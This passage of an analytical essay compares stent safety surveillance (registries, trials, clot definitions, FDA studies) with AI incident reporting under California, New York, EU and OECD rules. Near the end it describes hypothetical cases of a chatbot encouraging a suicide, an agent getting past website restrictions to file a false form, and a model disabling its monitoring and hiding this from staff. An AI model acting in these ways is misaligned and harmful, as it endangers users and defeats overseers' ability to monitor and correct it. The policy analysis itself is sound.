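The results for the first six months support this explanation. Serruys and Daemen, citing the Vienna presentation in *The SCAAR registry or the Swedish yo-yo*, report that among patients treated in 2005, those with drug-eluting stents had 31% fewer deaths and heart attacks in that period. They add that registries in western Denmark and Rotterdam also showed lower mortality, and that the difference appeared within a month. Restenosis usually takes three to twelve months to develop, so preventing it can hardly save many lives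 in the first month, and randomised trials had found no reduction in deaths. Many cardiologists found the early advantage comforting, but its likeliest cause is that doctors gave bare-metal stents to the patients who were already closest to death. That bias would also make the later, reassuring analysis too favourable.

Differences between hospitals also complicate the comparison. Serruys and Daemen report that the share of patients given drug-eluting stents ranged from 0.4% at one centre to 62% at another. The European Society of Cardiology gives a range of 1% to 52%, and adds that the hospital influenced which stent a patient received more than any other factor. This variation helps in one way, since two similar patients may have received different stents merely because they lived in different towns, but it also makes a comparison of stents partly a comparison of hospitals. Nine of the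 26 centres performed fewer than 400 procedures a year, and low-volume centres tend to have worse results. Serruys and Daemen knew of no published adjustment for the differences in stent use between centres.

Doctors may also have become better at using the new stents. Stefan James wrote in the Swedish medical journal Läkartidningen (2009) that the excess in 2003 was probably due to both poorer choice of patients and implantation technique that was not yet optimal. That is plausible for a new product, but the registry has little direct evidence for it. The researchers mention rising balloon pressure, which presses the stent more firmly into the artery wall. *The SCAAR-scare in perspective* shows the average pressure rising from 16.7 to 18.4 atmospheres, but only between late 2006 and late 2008, after nearly all the patients in the study had received their stents.

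Longer treatment with clopidogrel is harder still to assess. Swedish doctors increasingly prescribed it for a year, but SCAAR did not record how long patients took it. If longer treatment explains the improvement, some of the harm may only have been postponed. A patient who received a stent in December 2006 and took clopidogrel for twelve months would have stopped at about the time the follow-up ended. (Researchers have since linked SCAAR to Sweden's register of dispensed drugs.)

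Chance probably exaggerated the first result, as it often does when a finding attracts attention because it is large. Chance could also have made 2003 stand out. Drug-eluting stents accounted for only about 19% of single-stent patients that year, and one of four years can show a significant excess even if the true risk is the same in all four.

Serruys and Daemen concluded in 2007 that nobody had a clear explanation, and the 2009 analysis did not really provide one. Patient selection looks like the strongest candidate because it also accounts for the early advantage. But bias could have affected the favorable results as much as the unfavorable ones, and the same group's findings later changed again. Lange and Hillis (2012), in *Do Drug-Eluting Stents Reduce Death?*, point out that the group's next large study found fewer deaths with drug-eluting stents.

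### The price of the scare

Drug-eluting stents rose from 22% of stents used in Sweden in 2003 to 53% in 2005. Their share fell below 20% after the 2007 paper, according to Serruys and Daemen. The registry's researchers describe a slow recovery from about 10% to 30%. The paper cannot account for the whole decline, because monthly use had peaked in December 2005, nine months before the Barcelona meeting.

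The alarm affected more than stent sales. Medical authorities in Sweden, Britain and other European countries responded officially, and the directors of Serruys's hospital in Rotterdam asked for an analysis of seven years of the hospital's own patients. Joost Daemen wrote in a commentary on the 2007 paper that NICE, which advises Britain's health service, reversed a recommendation against the stents. Läkartidningen reports that media coverage worried thousands of Swedish patients who already had the stents and could not exchange them.

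By a rough estimate, the fall in drug-eluting stent use in Sweden led to 120 to 150 extra cases of restenosis a year. Doctors there performed about 14,000 procedures a year, so when the share using drug-eluting stents fell from 53% to between 10% and 20%, 4,600 to 6,000 more patients a year received bare-metal stents. James, Stenestrand and colleagues calculated that doctors had to treat 39 narrowings with drug-eluting stents to prevent one case of restenosis. The number of extra cases would be lower if doctors kept the drug-eluting stents for high-risk patients, and higher if many patients had more than one narrowing.

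American researchers measured the effect more directly. In *Acceptance, panic, and partial recovery*, Krone, Rao and colleagues (2010) found in a national registry that concerns about late clots reduced the use of drug-eluting stents from over 90% of first stents to 64%, before it recovered to 76% by mid-2009. In *Clinical and economic outcomes of liberal versus selective drug-eluting stent use*, Venkitachalam, Lei and colleagues (2011) followed 10,144 patients at 55 American centres where use fell from 92% to 68%. The proportion who needed another procedure on the same narrowing within a year rose from 4.1% to 5.1%. Deaths and heart attacks did not change, and the average cost of heart care fell by $401 per patient.

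Because 24 in 100 patients had switched stents, one extra procedure per 100 patients is one for every 24 who switched. That is reasonably close to the Swedish figure of one in 39. However, Venkitachalam and colleagues compared two periods, and other aspects of treatment may have changed between them.

*Trends in Bare-Metal Stent Use in the United States* (Rymer, Harrison and colleagues, 2016) reached a more reassuring conclusion. Among older Americans insured by Medicare, the use of bare-metal stents rose from 15.8% to 40.9% of procedures. The proportion of bare-metal patients who needed a repeat procedure within a year fell from 14.6% to 12.8%, and their rate of death or heart attack did not rise. But this is weak evidence that the switch did no harm. After the warnings, doctors gave bare-metal stents to more patients at low risk of restenosis, which would improve the group's average even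 if some of those patients would have done better with a drug-eluting stent. Rymer and colleagues adjusted for recorded differences between the patients, but unrecorded differences could still have affected the results.

The scare therefore did fairly little physical harm, mainly because doctors had an acceptable alternative. Some of the decline in use may even have been sensible. James and colleagues still recommended in 2009 that doctors reserve drug-eluting stents for patients at high risk of restenosis, since others gained little for the extra cost. Venkitachalam and colleagues estimated that using the stents in nearly everyone cost $433,000 for each additional year of life in full health.

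Ignoring a true alarm could have done far more harm. The European Society of Cardiology estimated that about 8 million people worldwide had received drug-eluting stents by September 2007. Five extra deaths per 1,000 patients a year would have been 40,000 extra deaths a year. A regulator who knew only the 2007 result would have had good reason to accept a few more repeat procedures while waiting for better data.

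### Only a hypothesis?

SCAAR describes its stent comparisons as "hypothesis generating", meaning that they can suggest an effect for a randomised trial to test but cannot establish one. The events of 2007 support this view. As Daemen observes in his commentary, trials comparing the two kinds of stent had found no significant difference in deaths, and results from registries in Denmark, Ontario and Massachusetts tended to contradict SCAAR's. He thought it remarkable that doctors had changed their practice so much because of one registry paper and a meta-analysis that lacked individual patient data.

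*The SCAAR-scare in perspective* accepts that registry data should mainly generate hypotheses, but argues that large registries remain important where no adequate trial exists, especially for rare events. No trial in 2007 was large enough to settle whether drug-eluting stents increased deaths, but doctors still had to choose a stent, and calling the registry's result a hypothesis did not help them decide.

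The Swedish researchers did not always follow their own rule. In 2009 they concluded that "the use of drug-eluting stents is safe", a firm causal claim based on the same kind of data and much the same adjustment as the alarm. If the increase in deaths was only a hypothesis, they should have treated the absence of an increase as a hypothesis too.

A trial large enough to test the 2007 result would have been difficult but probably not impossible. To detect five extra deaths per 1,000 patients a year, it would have needed about 11,000 patients in each arm, followed for a year beyond the six-month mark, by the same formula that gives 3,900 for clots. The DAPT trial later enrolled about as many patients as those two arms combined, although it randomised fewer than half of them. A trial with 11,000 patients per arm could have shown whether drug-eluting stents raised late mortality by a third, but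 it would have been too small to detect an increase of 3% to 7%, which is about what the extra clots would produce.

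## What registries found later, and how well required studies were carried out

SCAAR had withdrawn its warning about deaths, but its 2009 data still showed late clots twice as often in drug-eluting stents as in bare-metal ones. If registries and company studies are worth copying for AI, the registries should have kept producing reliable answers about later products, and companies should have carried out the studies that regulators required. The record on both is mixed.

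### Newer stents after ten years

Manufacturers gave newer drug-eluting stents thinner struts and changed the drug and its coating. In *Stent thrombosis rates the first year and beyond*, Varenhorst, Lindholm and colleagues (2018) used SCAAR to compare 103,075 of these stents with 18,633 older drug-eluting stents and 85,583 bare-metal ones, all implanted between 2007 and early 2014. After the first year, the older drug-eluting stents clotted 1.82 times as often as bare metal (95% confidence interval 1.47 to 2.25). The newer ones clotted 1.21 times as often (0.94 to 1.56), which the researchers call similar to bare metal, although the interval includes a rate about 50% higher. The newer stents had a third fewer clots after the first year than the older drug-eluting ones.

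Better drugs could explain part of that improvement. Ticagrelor was replacing clopidogrel in Sweden at the time, and patients had taken ticagrelor before the procedure for 40% of the newer stents but only 0.2% of the older ones. SCAAR still did not record how long patients stayed on treatment.

Randomised trials help here because all their patients received clopidogrel. *Ten-year patterns of stent thrombosis after percutaneous coronary intervention* (Coughlan, Maeng and colleagues, 2022) pooled the records of 9,700 people from five trials. Over ten years, 1.0% of patients with newer stents had a confirmed clot, compared with 3.5% of those with early drug-eluting stents. The table gives the number of clots per 1,000 patients a year.

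| Time since implantation | Newer stents | Early drug-eluting stents |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days to 1 year | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| 1 to 5 years | 0.7 | 4.8 |
| 5 to 10 years | 0.5 | 2.0 |

Between the first and fifth years, the early stents' clotting rate was just under 0.5% a year, close to the 0.6% that had alarmed cardiologists in Bern and Rotterdam. It then fell by more than half, though the later figure is based on only 11 clots. Leif Thuesen was therefore probably right to doubt that the risk would keep growing at a steady pace. The five years of follow-up in the FDA's 2008 draft would have ended before the decline became visible.

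Between the first and fifth years, the early stents clotted seven times as often as the newer ones, but both rates were well below the draft's ceiling of 1% a year.

Only two of the five trials randomly assigned patients to early or newer stents. The other three contributed patients with only one kind, so the comparison relies partly on statistical adjustment. Between 83% and 99% of patients had complete ten-year follow-up, depending on the trial, and one trial supplied data on clots for only five years. The researchers left out a sixth trial because its lead investigator would not share patient records. Even so, very late clots were far less common with newer stents than with the first ones in both the trials and the registry, and only a large hidden bias would reverse that finding.

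### Absorb, the stent that dissolved

Abbott's Absorb scaffold, a stent that released everolimus, was designed to dissolve within about three years, after the artery had healed, so that nothing would remain for a clot to form on. The FDA approved it in July 2016 and warned doctors about it in March 2017.

The warning came from ABSORB III, a trial of 2,008 patients that compared Absorb with Abbott's own metal stent, Xience. According to MDedge's *Absorb bioresorbable scaffold folds*, the trial's two-year results showed significantly more failures at the treated site with Absorb. Patients with two years of follow-up by March 2017 must have received their scaffolds more than a year before approval. The results were available soon after approval because the trial had started early and Abbott kept following both groups.

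In April 2017 Abbott sent hospitals a hazard alert, which the FDA's recall database lists as a recall, citing higher rates of heart attacks and clots with Absorb than with Xience. It stopped selling Absorb worldwide on 14 September, 14 months after the American approval. A spokeswoman told MDedge that the decision was commercial and unrelated to safety. Cardiac Interventions Today's *Abbott Will Stop Sales of Absorb Bioresorbable Vascular Scaffold System* (2017) also gives low sales as the reason, though six months of safety warnings probably hurt sales. The trial's three-year results, which again favoured Xience, appeared in late October, according to the American College of Cardiology's *FDA Issues Provider Update Letter on ABSORB Analyses* (2017).

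For European patients, the response took longer than fourteen months. Swedish doctors had given Absorb to at least 161 people by the end of 2013, two and a half years before the FDA approved it. SCAAR enrolled them all, but there were too few for a quick answer. In *Long-Term Outcome of Percutaneous Coronary Intervention Using Absorb Bioresorbable Scaffold*, Saidi-Seresht, von Koch and colleagues (2025) could match only 583 Absorb patients with 1,377 similar patients who had metal drug-eluting stents. A later trial, ABSORB IV, found clots in 1.7% of Absorb patients within five years, which would be about ten patients out of 583.

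The Swedish comparison eventually confirmed the trials. Clots were 2.48 times as common with Absorb (1.03 to 5.98), and repeat procedures at the treated site were 1.56 times as common. Overall rates of death and heart attack did not differ significantly.

After three years, when the scaffold should have dissolved, Absorb patients had about half as many heart attacks as the others (ratio 0.49, confidence interval 0.28 to 0.88). The inventors of dissolving stents had hoped for this result, but it is weak evidence. Saidi-Seresht and colleagues tested six outcomes after three years without correcting for the number of tests. If those outcomes were independent, chance would produce at least one result this strong about 9% of the time. The analysis also left out patients who had already had the event being studied, and earlier trials had not found such a benefit.

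### A death signal in the leg

Doctors also use balloons and stents coated with paclitaxel, the drug on the Taxus stent, to keep arteries in the upper leg open. In December 2018 Katsanos and colleagues pooled 28 randomised trials of these devices and reported more deaths among patients who had received the drug. The increase seemed to begin two years after treatment, according to the FDA's *Paclitaxel-Coated Balloons and Stents for Peripheral Arterial Disease*. The agency wrote to doctors in January and March 2019 and then analysed the trials behind its own approvals. It found that five years after treatment, the risk of death was 1.57 times as high with the coated devices (1.16 to 2.13).

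The trials were not designed to answer a question about deaths. *Data sources and applied methods for paclitaxel safety signal discernment* (Gressler, Avila-Tang and colleagues, 2024) lists 15 trials that companies ran before approval, each with 100 to 532 patients. Most measured whether the artery stayed open. In June 2019, the FDA's advisers complained that the evidence lacked individual patient records, causes of death, dose details and information about patients who had dropped out.

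Suppose a trial gives the coated device to 300 people and an uncoated one to 150, and after five years it has lost touch with 45 people in the first group and 22 in the second. Among those it can still trace, 36 of 255 and 12 of 128 have died, so the risk of death is 1.5 times as high with the coated device. If the researchers then trace the missing patients and find five more deaths in each group, the ratio falls to 1.2.

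The manufacturers pooled their trials again, with longer follow-up and more complete records of who was still alive, and the excess deaths no longer pointed to a risk from the drug. In July 2023 the FDA withdrew its warning in a letter, *Paclitaxel-Coated Devices to Treat Peripheral Arterial Disease Unlikely to Increase Risk* (2023). The letter also cited five other studies, but their average follow-up ranged from 1.7 to 3.5 years, too short to show much about the fifth year.

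One of the five, a study of American Medicare patients called SAFE-PAD, has since become much more informative. *State-of-the-Art Definitive Femoropopliteal Lesion Treatment*, a 2026 review, reports that SAFE-PAD found no increase in deaths among 168,553 patients followed for up to 6.3 years. Unlike the trials, SAFE-PAD did not assign the devices at random.

The day after the FDA's letter, Raja and Secemsky (2023) asked in the subtitle of *Late Mortality and Paclitaxel-Coated Devices* whether the controversy had finally ended. The FDA had relied partly on interim results from SWEDEPAD, a pair of Swedish trials that randomly assigned patients within a national registry. The final results of SWEDEPAD 2, which covered people with leg pain when walking, reopened the controversy.

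According to *The ups and downs of paclitaxel-coated balloons and paclitaxel eluting stents*, a commentary from January 2026, coated devices did not improve patients' quality of life after a year. Over a median of 7.1 years, the risk of death was 1.18 times as high with the drug, but the confidence interval (0.94 to 1.48) is consistent with no difference. The risk did not differ up to four years, but at five years it was 1.47 times as high with the drug, with 4.6 deaths per 100 patients a year compared with 3.3 without it.

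The European Society for Vascular Surgery then advised doctors to use the coated devices more selectively in these patients. In *When should clinical practice guidelines change?*, published in September, Fanelli, Holden and other interventional radiologists (2026) object that one trial should not outweigh more than 15 years of evidence. They point out that death was not the trial's main outcome and that nobody has found how such small doses could kill people years later. They add that an excess of deaths confined to one period could be chance, and that the trial mixed many different devices.

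The FDA's analysis had already singled out the five-year mark in 2019, so the SWEDEPAD 2 result is partly a test of an existing suspicion, which weakens the argument that it was due to chance. However, the re-traced trials and SAFE-PAD make an increase as large as 57% unlikely. A small increase remains possible, and it matters more if patients feel no better. Fanelli and colleagues reply that the devices were built to prevent repeat procedures, which they cut by roughly 40% to 60%.

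Outside researchers raised this concern from published trials, and manufacturers weakened the evidence for it with more complete records of the same patients. The question is still unsettled nearly eight years after Katsanos's paper.

### What became of the required studies

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for the US Congress. Its report *Medical Devices* (2015) covers 313 post-approval studies that the FDA ordered between January 2007 and February 2015. Companies had completed 20% of them, 72% were still running, and 8% were inactive, for instance because the company no longer sold the device.

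A low completion rate can reflect how recently studies were ordered rather than failure, since a five-year study ordered in 2012 could not have finished by 2015. The FDA classed only 43 of the 225 ongoing studies as delayed, but its "adequate" category also included studies that had barely begun. FDA officials blamed delays mainly on recruitment, which is hard because patients and doctors gain little from joining a study of a device they can already get.

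Later figures are better. Rathi, Krumholz and colleagues examined the 33 studies that the FDA had required for high-risk devices approved in 2010 and 2011. *Characteristics of Clinical Studies Conducted Over the Total Product Life Cycle* (2015) reported that companies had completed six of them. *Postmarket Clinical Evidence for High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices* (2020) put the number at 25, or 76%. Of the 171 studies of the same devices that companies or researchers had started voluntarily, only 88, or 51%, were complete. This is some evidence that a regulator's order helps, although the voluntary studies may have been more ambitious.

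Completed studies did not always become public. Of all 204 studies, required and voluntary, 75 had published final results by early 2020, and the typical wait from the start of a study was 5.1 years. (*Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* applies this figure of roughly one in three to the required studies alone, which makes them look worse than they were.)

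The small size of required studies was a bigger problem than failure to complete them. *Assessing the safety and effectiveness of devices* (Reynolds, Rising and colleagues, 2014) examined 223 studies that the FDA ordered between 2005 and 2011 and found a median required size of 350 patients. If 0.6% of patients have a very late clot each year, a study of 350 patients would average about two cases a year, with a one-in-eight chance of none. In the 2015 analysis by Rathi and colleagues, the required studies had a median of 222 patients, slightly fewer than the 241 in the main trials before approval. A study of that size can detect harms that take longer to appear, but not rarer ones. Abbott's XIENCE V USA study was an exception, with 8,061 patients.

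Many studies also had no comparison group. Rathi and colleagues found none in 16 of the 26 post-approval studies completed by 2014. The GAO's report gives a more favorable impression because it describes 69% of required studies as cohorts that compare users of a device with non-users. But the report mentions no second group in its own example, a study that followed women with one type of breast implant for ten years. The GAO probably applied a textbook definition to any study that followed patients forward in time.

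FDA reviewers noted weak follow-up, protocol problems or bias in more than a third of the heart-device studies completed over eight years, according to Citeline's *Postapproval Cardio Studies Challenged By Enrollment, Protocol Issues*.

Companies risked little by falling behind on required studies. By 2014 the FDA had never issued a warning letter or a penalty over a post-approval study, according to Reynolds and colleagues. The agency often approved a device before agreeing on a study plan, and agreement then typically took another 180 days.

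The FDA can also order a study when a problem emerges after approval, but this power has produced even less. Between May 2008 and February 2015 the agency ordered 392 such studies, mostly of metal hips and surgical mesh, of which companies had completed eight. The GAO counted 88% as inactive. About a third of those had been merged into other studies, which is reasonable when one company makes several similar models. The law normally limits these studies to 36 months, which is too short to detect much of the harm seen with early stents. The agency's public list, which includes entries from late 2023, still marks a study of an artificial jaw joint ordered in February 2011 as "Progress Inadequate".

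The FDA asked for a label change after 53% of the completed required studies that Reynolds and colleagues examined. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* describes research in which 40% of devices with a required study later had a serious recall, compared with 23% of those without. The difference may be because the studies exposed faults, or because the FDA ordered them for the devices that worried it most.

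### Late, missing and unreported

Nobody knows how many incidents never reach the FDA, and the best measurements are old. In 1987 the GAO found that hospital staff had told manufacturers about only 51% of the equipment problems they knew of. GAO testimony two years later cited a study of ten hospitals in which the FDA had learned of fewer than 1% of device problems. Reporting has probably improved since then, because hospitals now have legal duties to report that they lacked at the time.

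BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* summarises a study of 4.4 million manufacturers' reports received between September 2019 and December 2022. Manufacturers must report an event within 30 days of learning of it. The study found that 71% of the reports met that deadline and 14% were late, two-thirds of them by more than five months. The late reports included 1,004 deaths. The remaining reports had missing or invalid dates, and the summary's opening figure of 1.2 million late reports wrongly includes these.

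Among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those for high-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9% for low-risk devices. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports, so the FDA could reduce late reporting considerably by pursuing a few companies.

The FDA considers this kind of reporting inadequate, according to the GAO's *Medical Devices* (2024). In 2012 Congress told the agency to build an active system, which would search health records and insurance claims for signs of harm instead of waiting for reports. Twelve years later, the FDA was planning to start with two devices. It was short of money, and hospital records and claims often did not show which device a patient had received.

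### What the successes had in common

Having a comparison group made the most difference. ABSORB III exposed the scaffold's faults because it compared Absorb patients with Xience patients. A registry without a comparison group, like the one Cordis ran for Cypher, could not have exposed them.

Completeness mattered nearly as much in the paclitaxel dispute, where tracing missing patients changed the answer. But enrolling everyone in one country is not enough when few people there use the product. SCAAR had only 583 Absorb patients, so several countries would have had to pool their records to find the problem sooner.

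Linkage, the ability to find a patient again through other records, makes long follow-up affordable. It also lets researchers run a randomised trial within a registry, as in SWEDEPAD 2, which avoids the unfair comparisons that affected SCAAR in 2007. SWEDEPAD 2 did not end the paclitaxel dispute, because even a well-designed trial of about 1,100 people leaves a wide margin of error on deaths.

The case for independence is less simple, because Abbott's own trial found the fault in Absorb and manufacturers held the records that weakened the paclitaxel alarm. A company can produce trustworthy evidence against its own product if it has committed in advance to a comparison and to publishing the result. Outsiders were more important for raising questions that no company had planned to ask. They did this in 2006 and 2018, and both times they had to start without the full data.

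These cases probably make the system look better than it was, because each concerns a harm that somebody noticed. If a device slightly raised the risk of a common illness and was studied in 350 patients with no comparison group, it could have stayed on sale for years without appearing in this literature.

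## Defining the event and identifying the product

The studies in the stent dispute did not all count the same event. Abbott's XIENCE V study included probable clots, so its clot rate could include a patient who had a heart attack near the stent but never had an X-ray examination. The rate in Bern and Rotterdam would have left that patient out.

According to *Understanding the Late Outcomes of Drug-eluting Stents*, the manufacturers' trials used their own definition, counting a late clot only if the patient had a heart attack traceable to the treated artery, an X-ray showed a clot or a complete blockage, and nobody had repeated the procedure on that artery in the meantime. *A prospective evaluation of the safety and efficacy of the TAXUS Element* gives a looser definition, used in two of Boston Scientific's Taxus trials, that included any acute heart attack in the area supplied by the treated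 artery and any cardiac death in the first 30 days without another obvious cause.

The Academic Research Consortium, an informal collaboration between academic research organisations in the United States and Europe, met in Washington in January 2006 and in Dublin that June to agree on one set of definitions. Both meetings took place before the alarm in Barcelona. *Clinical end points in coronary stent trials* (2007), which published the definitions, reports that the FDA took part, as did every manufacturer then working with the agency on trials of drug-eluting stents.

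### Definite, probable and possible

The consortium graded each suspected clot by the strength of the evidence:

- A clot is definite if an X-ray shows it in the stent or within 5 millimetres of it, and the patient also has symptoms or test results that point to a sudden loss of blood supply. An autopsy, or tissue that doctors remove from the artery, can also confirm it.
- A clot is probable if the patient has a heart attack in the area that the stented artery supplies, without X-ray confirmation or another obvious cause. An unexplained death within 30 days also counts as probable.
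- A clot is possible if the patient dies without explanation after 30 days.

The consortium also divided clots in the first 30 days into "acute" ones, within the first 24 hours, and "subacute" ones, after that. With late and very late clots, this makes four time windows, all counted from when the patient leaves the procedure table. If doctors find a blocked stent by chance in a patient without symptoms, they record a "silent occlusion" rather than a clot, because gradual renewed narrowing is the more likely cause.

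*Stent thrombosis in randomized clinical trials of drug-eluting stents* (Mauri, Hsieh and colleagues, 2007) applied these grades to the trials of Cypher and Taxus. The table shows the share of patients who had a clot over four years. The figures that include possible clots come from *Understanding the Late Outcomes*.

| Clots counted | Cypher | Bare-metal, Cypher trials | Taxus | Bare-metal, Taxus trials |
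|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the trials' own definitions | 1.2% | 0.6% | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| Definite or probable | 1.5% | 1.7% | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| Definite, probable or possible | 3.6% | 3.3% | 3.2% | 3.5% |

Cypher stents had twice the clot rate of bare-metal stents by the trials' definitions, but a slightly lower rate when the researchers counted definite and probable clots. None of the differences was statistically significant. The reversal may have occurred because the trials had ignored clots that followed a repeat procedure, and patients with bare-metal stents had far more repeat procedures.

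*Understanding the Late Outcomes* regards counting clots that form after a second procedure as a weakness, because the original stent may not have caused them. That is reasonable if the question is whether the drug coating causes clots. But a patient choosing between two stents needs to know about every clot that each choice leads to, including these. The consortium's revision, *Standardized End Point Definitions for Coronary Intervention Trials* (Garcia-Garcia, McFadden and colleagues, 2018), suggests reporting clots after a second procedure under a separate name, "secondary" stent thrombosis.

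Under the new definitions, late clots were still more common with Cypher stents than with bare-metal ones. Between the first and fourth years, 0.9% of Cypher patients (roughly eight people) had a definite or probable clot, compared with 0.4% of bare-metal patients (roughly three or four people).

### A death at 14 months

Suppose a woman dies at home 14 months after receiving a stent, and nobody performs an autopsy. She is one of 2,000 patients in a study who entered their second year with a stent. During that year, four patients have definite clots, two have probable ones, and ten, including her, die without explanation.

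| Grades counted | Events | Rate in the second year | Upper 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definite | 4 | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Definite or probable | 6 | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Definite, probable or possible | 16 | 0.8% | 1.2% |

Her death counts only in the last row, which is also the only row where the stent would fail the 1% ceiling in the FDA's 2008 draft. An autopsy would move her death to "definite" if it found a clot in the stent, or remove it from the table if it found a burst blood vessel in the brain.

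Counting unexplained deaths as clots can also hide a real difference between stents. If a rival stent had three definite or probable clots and also ten unexplained deaths, the woman's stent would have twice as many clots by the stricter count (six against three) but only 23% more by the broader one (16 against 13).

Vranckx, Kint and colleagues (2008), in *Identifying stent thrombosis*, saw this problem when they applied the definitions to real cases, but thought dropping the "possible" grade would miss true late clots. They compare a patient in their eighties who dies unwitnessed overnight, nine months after the procedure, with a 56-year-old who dies suddenly while gardening, six days after stopping the anti-clotting drugs. Both deaths are graded as "possible" clots, but the second is much more suspicious.

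The consortium dropped the grade in 2018. Garcia-Garcia and colleagues explain that the share of deaths that are unexplained grows over time, which inflates the rate of very late clots. The woman's death would now count as a cardiovascular death of undetermined cause, which researchers should list separately. The revision also stopped counting an unexplained early death as a probable clot if the patient had received the stent during a major heart attack. Garcia-Garcia and colleagues advise researchers to report both the old and new counts when comparing results with earlier studies. The review *Stent Thrombosis* still describes all three of the older grades.

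### Who judges each case

In many stent trials, a clinical events committee applies the definition of an event. *Clinical event committees in coronary stent trials* (Vranckx, McFadden and colleagues, 2012) describes these committees. Each should have at least three practising physicians who have no other role in the trial and no financial interest in the sponsor. They should see the medical records without knowing the patient's identity or treatment.

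In RESOLUTE All Comers, a stent trial, three physicians independently reviewed each suspected event. If they agreed, their decision was final. Otherwise the committee met to discuss the case and voted if it could not reach a unanimous decision. It recorded its reasons so that others could check whether different meetings had treated similar cases alike.

The committee considered 1,606 possible events and accepted 769. Hospital investigators had reported only 654 of the possible events, and many of the others came from automatic searches of the trial's data for signs such as abnormal blood tests. Although the committee rejected more than half of the possible events, the count of stent clots rose from 17 before its review to 52 afterwards. Some of the additional clots would already have been in the files under headings such as heart attack or death.

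### What counts as an AI incident

AI laws decide whether an event counts, but they don't grade the evidence for it. California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which the text in AGORA defines as any of four events:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
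- harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- "loss of control" of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not apply in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

The large thresholds come from the definition of "catastrophic risk", which is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or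 user. One injury is enough for incidents involving stolen weights or loss of control, but the law's definitions do not explain "loss of control".

The New York State Legislature copied this definition in its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). An earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries.

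The EU's AI Act has no such threshold. It defines a "serious incident" as one in which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" a death or serious harm to someone's health, as Sidhu and colleagues quote it. Serious harm to property or the environment also counts, as do "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, defines an "AI incident" in similar terms but mostly without the word "serious". It uses "hazard" for what Mengesha and colleagues call "potential dangers", where the harm has not happened. Its definitions create no duty to report.

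The table applies these definitions to three invented cases.

| Case | California and New York | European Union | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man kills himself after months of talking to a chatbot that encouraged him | Not reportable | Reportable if the chatbot directly or indirectly led to his death | Incident, on the same condition |
| An agent gets past a website's restrictions and submits a false form, and nobody is hurt | Not reportable | Reportable only if it caused one of the listed harms, such as a breach of fundamental-rights law | Incident if it caused a listed harm, otherwise probably a hazard |
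| In a routine internal coding test, a model switches off its monitoring and hides this from staff, who notice in time | Reportable if this showed a materially increased catastrophic risk | Not reportable | Hazard |

California therefore covers a near miss that the EU leaves out, but omits a death that the EU covers. The EU duty applies only to certain AI systems and models. If both published their totals, comparing them would not show whether AI was more dangerous in either place.

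A thousand suicides like the first case would still fall outside California's law, unless a court interpreted "loss of control" very broadly. Each would be a separate incident with one death, and encouraging a suicide in conversation is not obviously on the law's list of catastrophic conduct. A similar rule for stents would have missed every late clot, because each clot harmed one patient. The limit makes sense for a law about catastrophes, but it means that reports made under the law would miss harms spread across many users in separate incidents.

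In the agent's case, California's clause on deception does not apply because the agent got around the website's controls, not its own developer's. The list of catastrophic conduct includes a cyberattack without human oversight, but one false form falls far short of $1 billion of damage. The near miss would also be excluded if the staff had designed the test to see whether the model would disable its monitoring. That exception spares developers from reporting every successful safety test, but it could be hard to establish afterwards whether a test was "designed to elicit" the behaviour.

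An AI incident registry could treat near misses as the consortium treated silent occlusions, recording them under their own name and leaving them out of the count of harms.

AI regulators could also adopt the events committee. Under SB 53, a developer explains why an incident qualifies, but need not file anything if it decides the incident does not. A state office reviews the reports developers file and can also consider reports from the public. An independent committee could instead review a sample of the borderline cases that developers rejected, with the companies' names removed.

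Such a committee would need to grade what the model did separately from the harm that followed. Chat records can show whether a chatbot encouraged a suicide, but not whether the man would have lived without it. Stent researchers face the same limit, since they classify a clot visible on an X-ray as "definite" even if a bare-metal stent would have clotted too.

### Which stent, and which model?

A report about a stent is of little use unless it identifies the stent. American rules now require most medical devices to carry a code called a unique device identifier. *Unique Device Identification* (2013), in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, describes the code's two parts. The device identifier is fixed and gives the manufacturer and the specific version or model. The production identifier adds details such as the lot, serial number and date of manufacture, if these are on the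 label, so investigators can trace one lot without suspecting the rest.

A manufacturer must assign a new device identifier when a change creates a new version, and may not reuse an old identifier for another product. According to RAPS, the FDA wanted these rules to speed up its review of incident reports and help it find the specific devices at fault. But the manufacturer has some freedom to decide what counts as a new version, because a "version or model" covers all devices with the same specifications, performance, size and composition "within limits set by the labeler".

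The name of an AI model identifies much less. Suppose a bank's chatbot gives a customer harmful advice. The bank may have written a system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before each conversation), fine-tuned the model (trained it further on the bank's own examples), and connected it to tools that can search accounts or move money. The developer may also have changed the safeguards that screen requests and answers. The same model could behave well at another bank, and changing any of these parts could remove the fault. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour often varied more within a release than between releases, which suggests that such details matter.

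California requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version, but the developer decides when a change is substantial. Incident reports under the California and New York laws must contain four items, none of which is the model's version. A careful developer would probably mention the version in the description, but a regulator could not rely on that. The regulator might also need to know what other software was involved, since California excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute" to the harm.

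One code for each complete setup would not work well either. Five model versions, four sets of safeguards and 20 system prompts give 400 combinations. If 80 incidents occurred, the average would be 0.2 per combination, too few to calculate a useful rate. Recording each part in its own field would be better, because researchers could then group incidents by safeguard or by model version. The record should also allow several versions with dates, just as SCAAR lists all of a returning patient's stents.

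### Four problems with counting incidents

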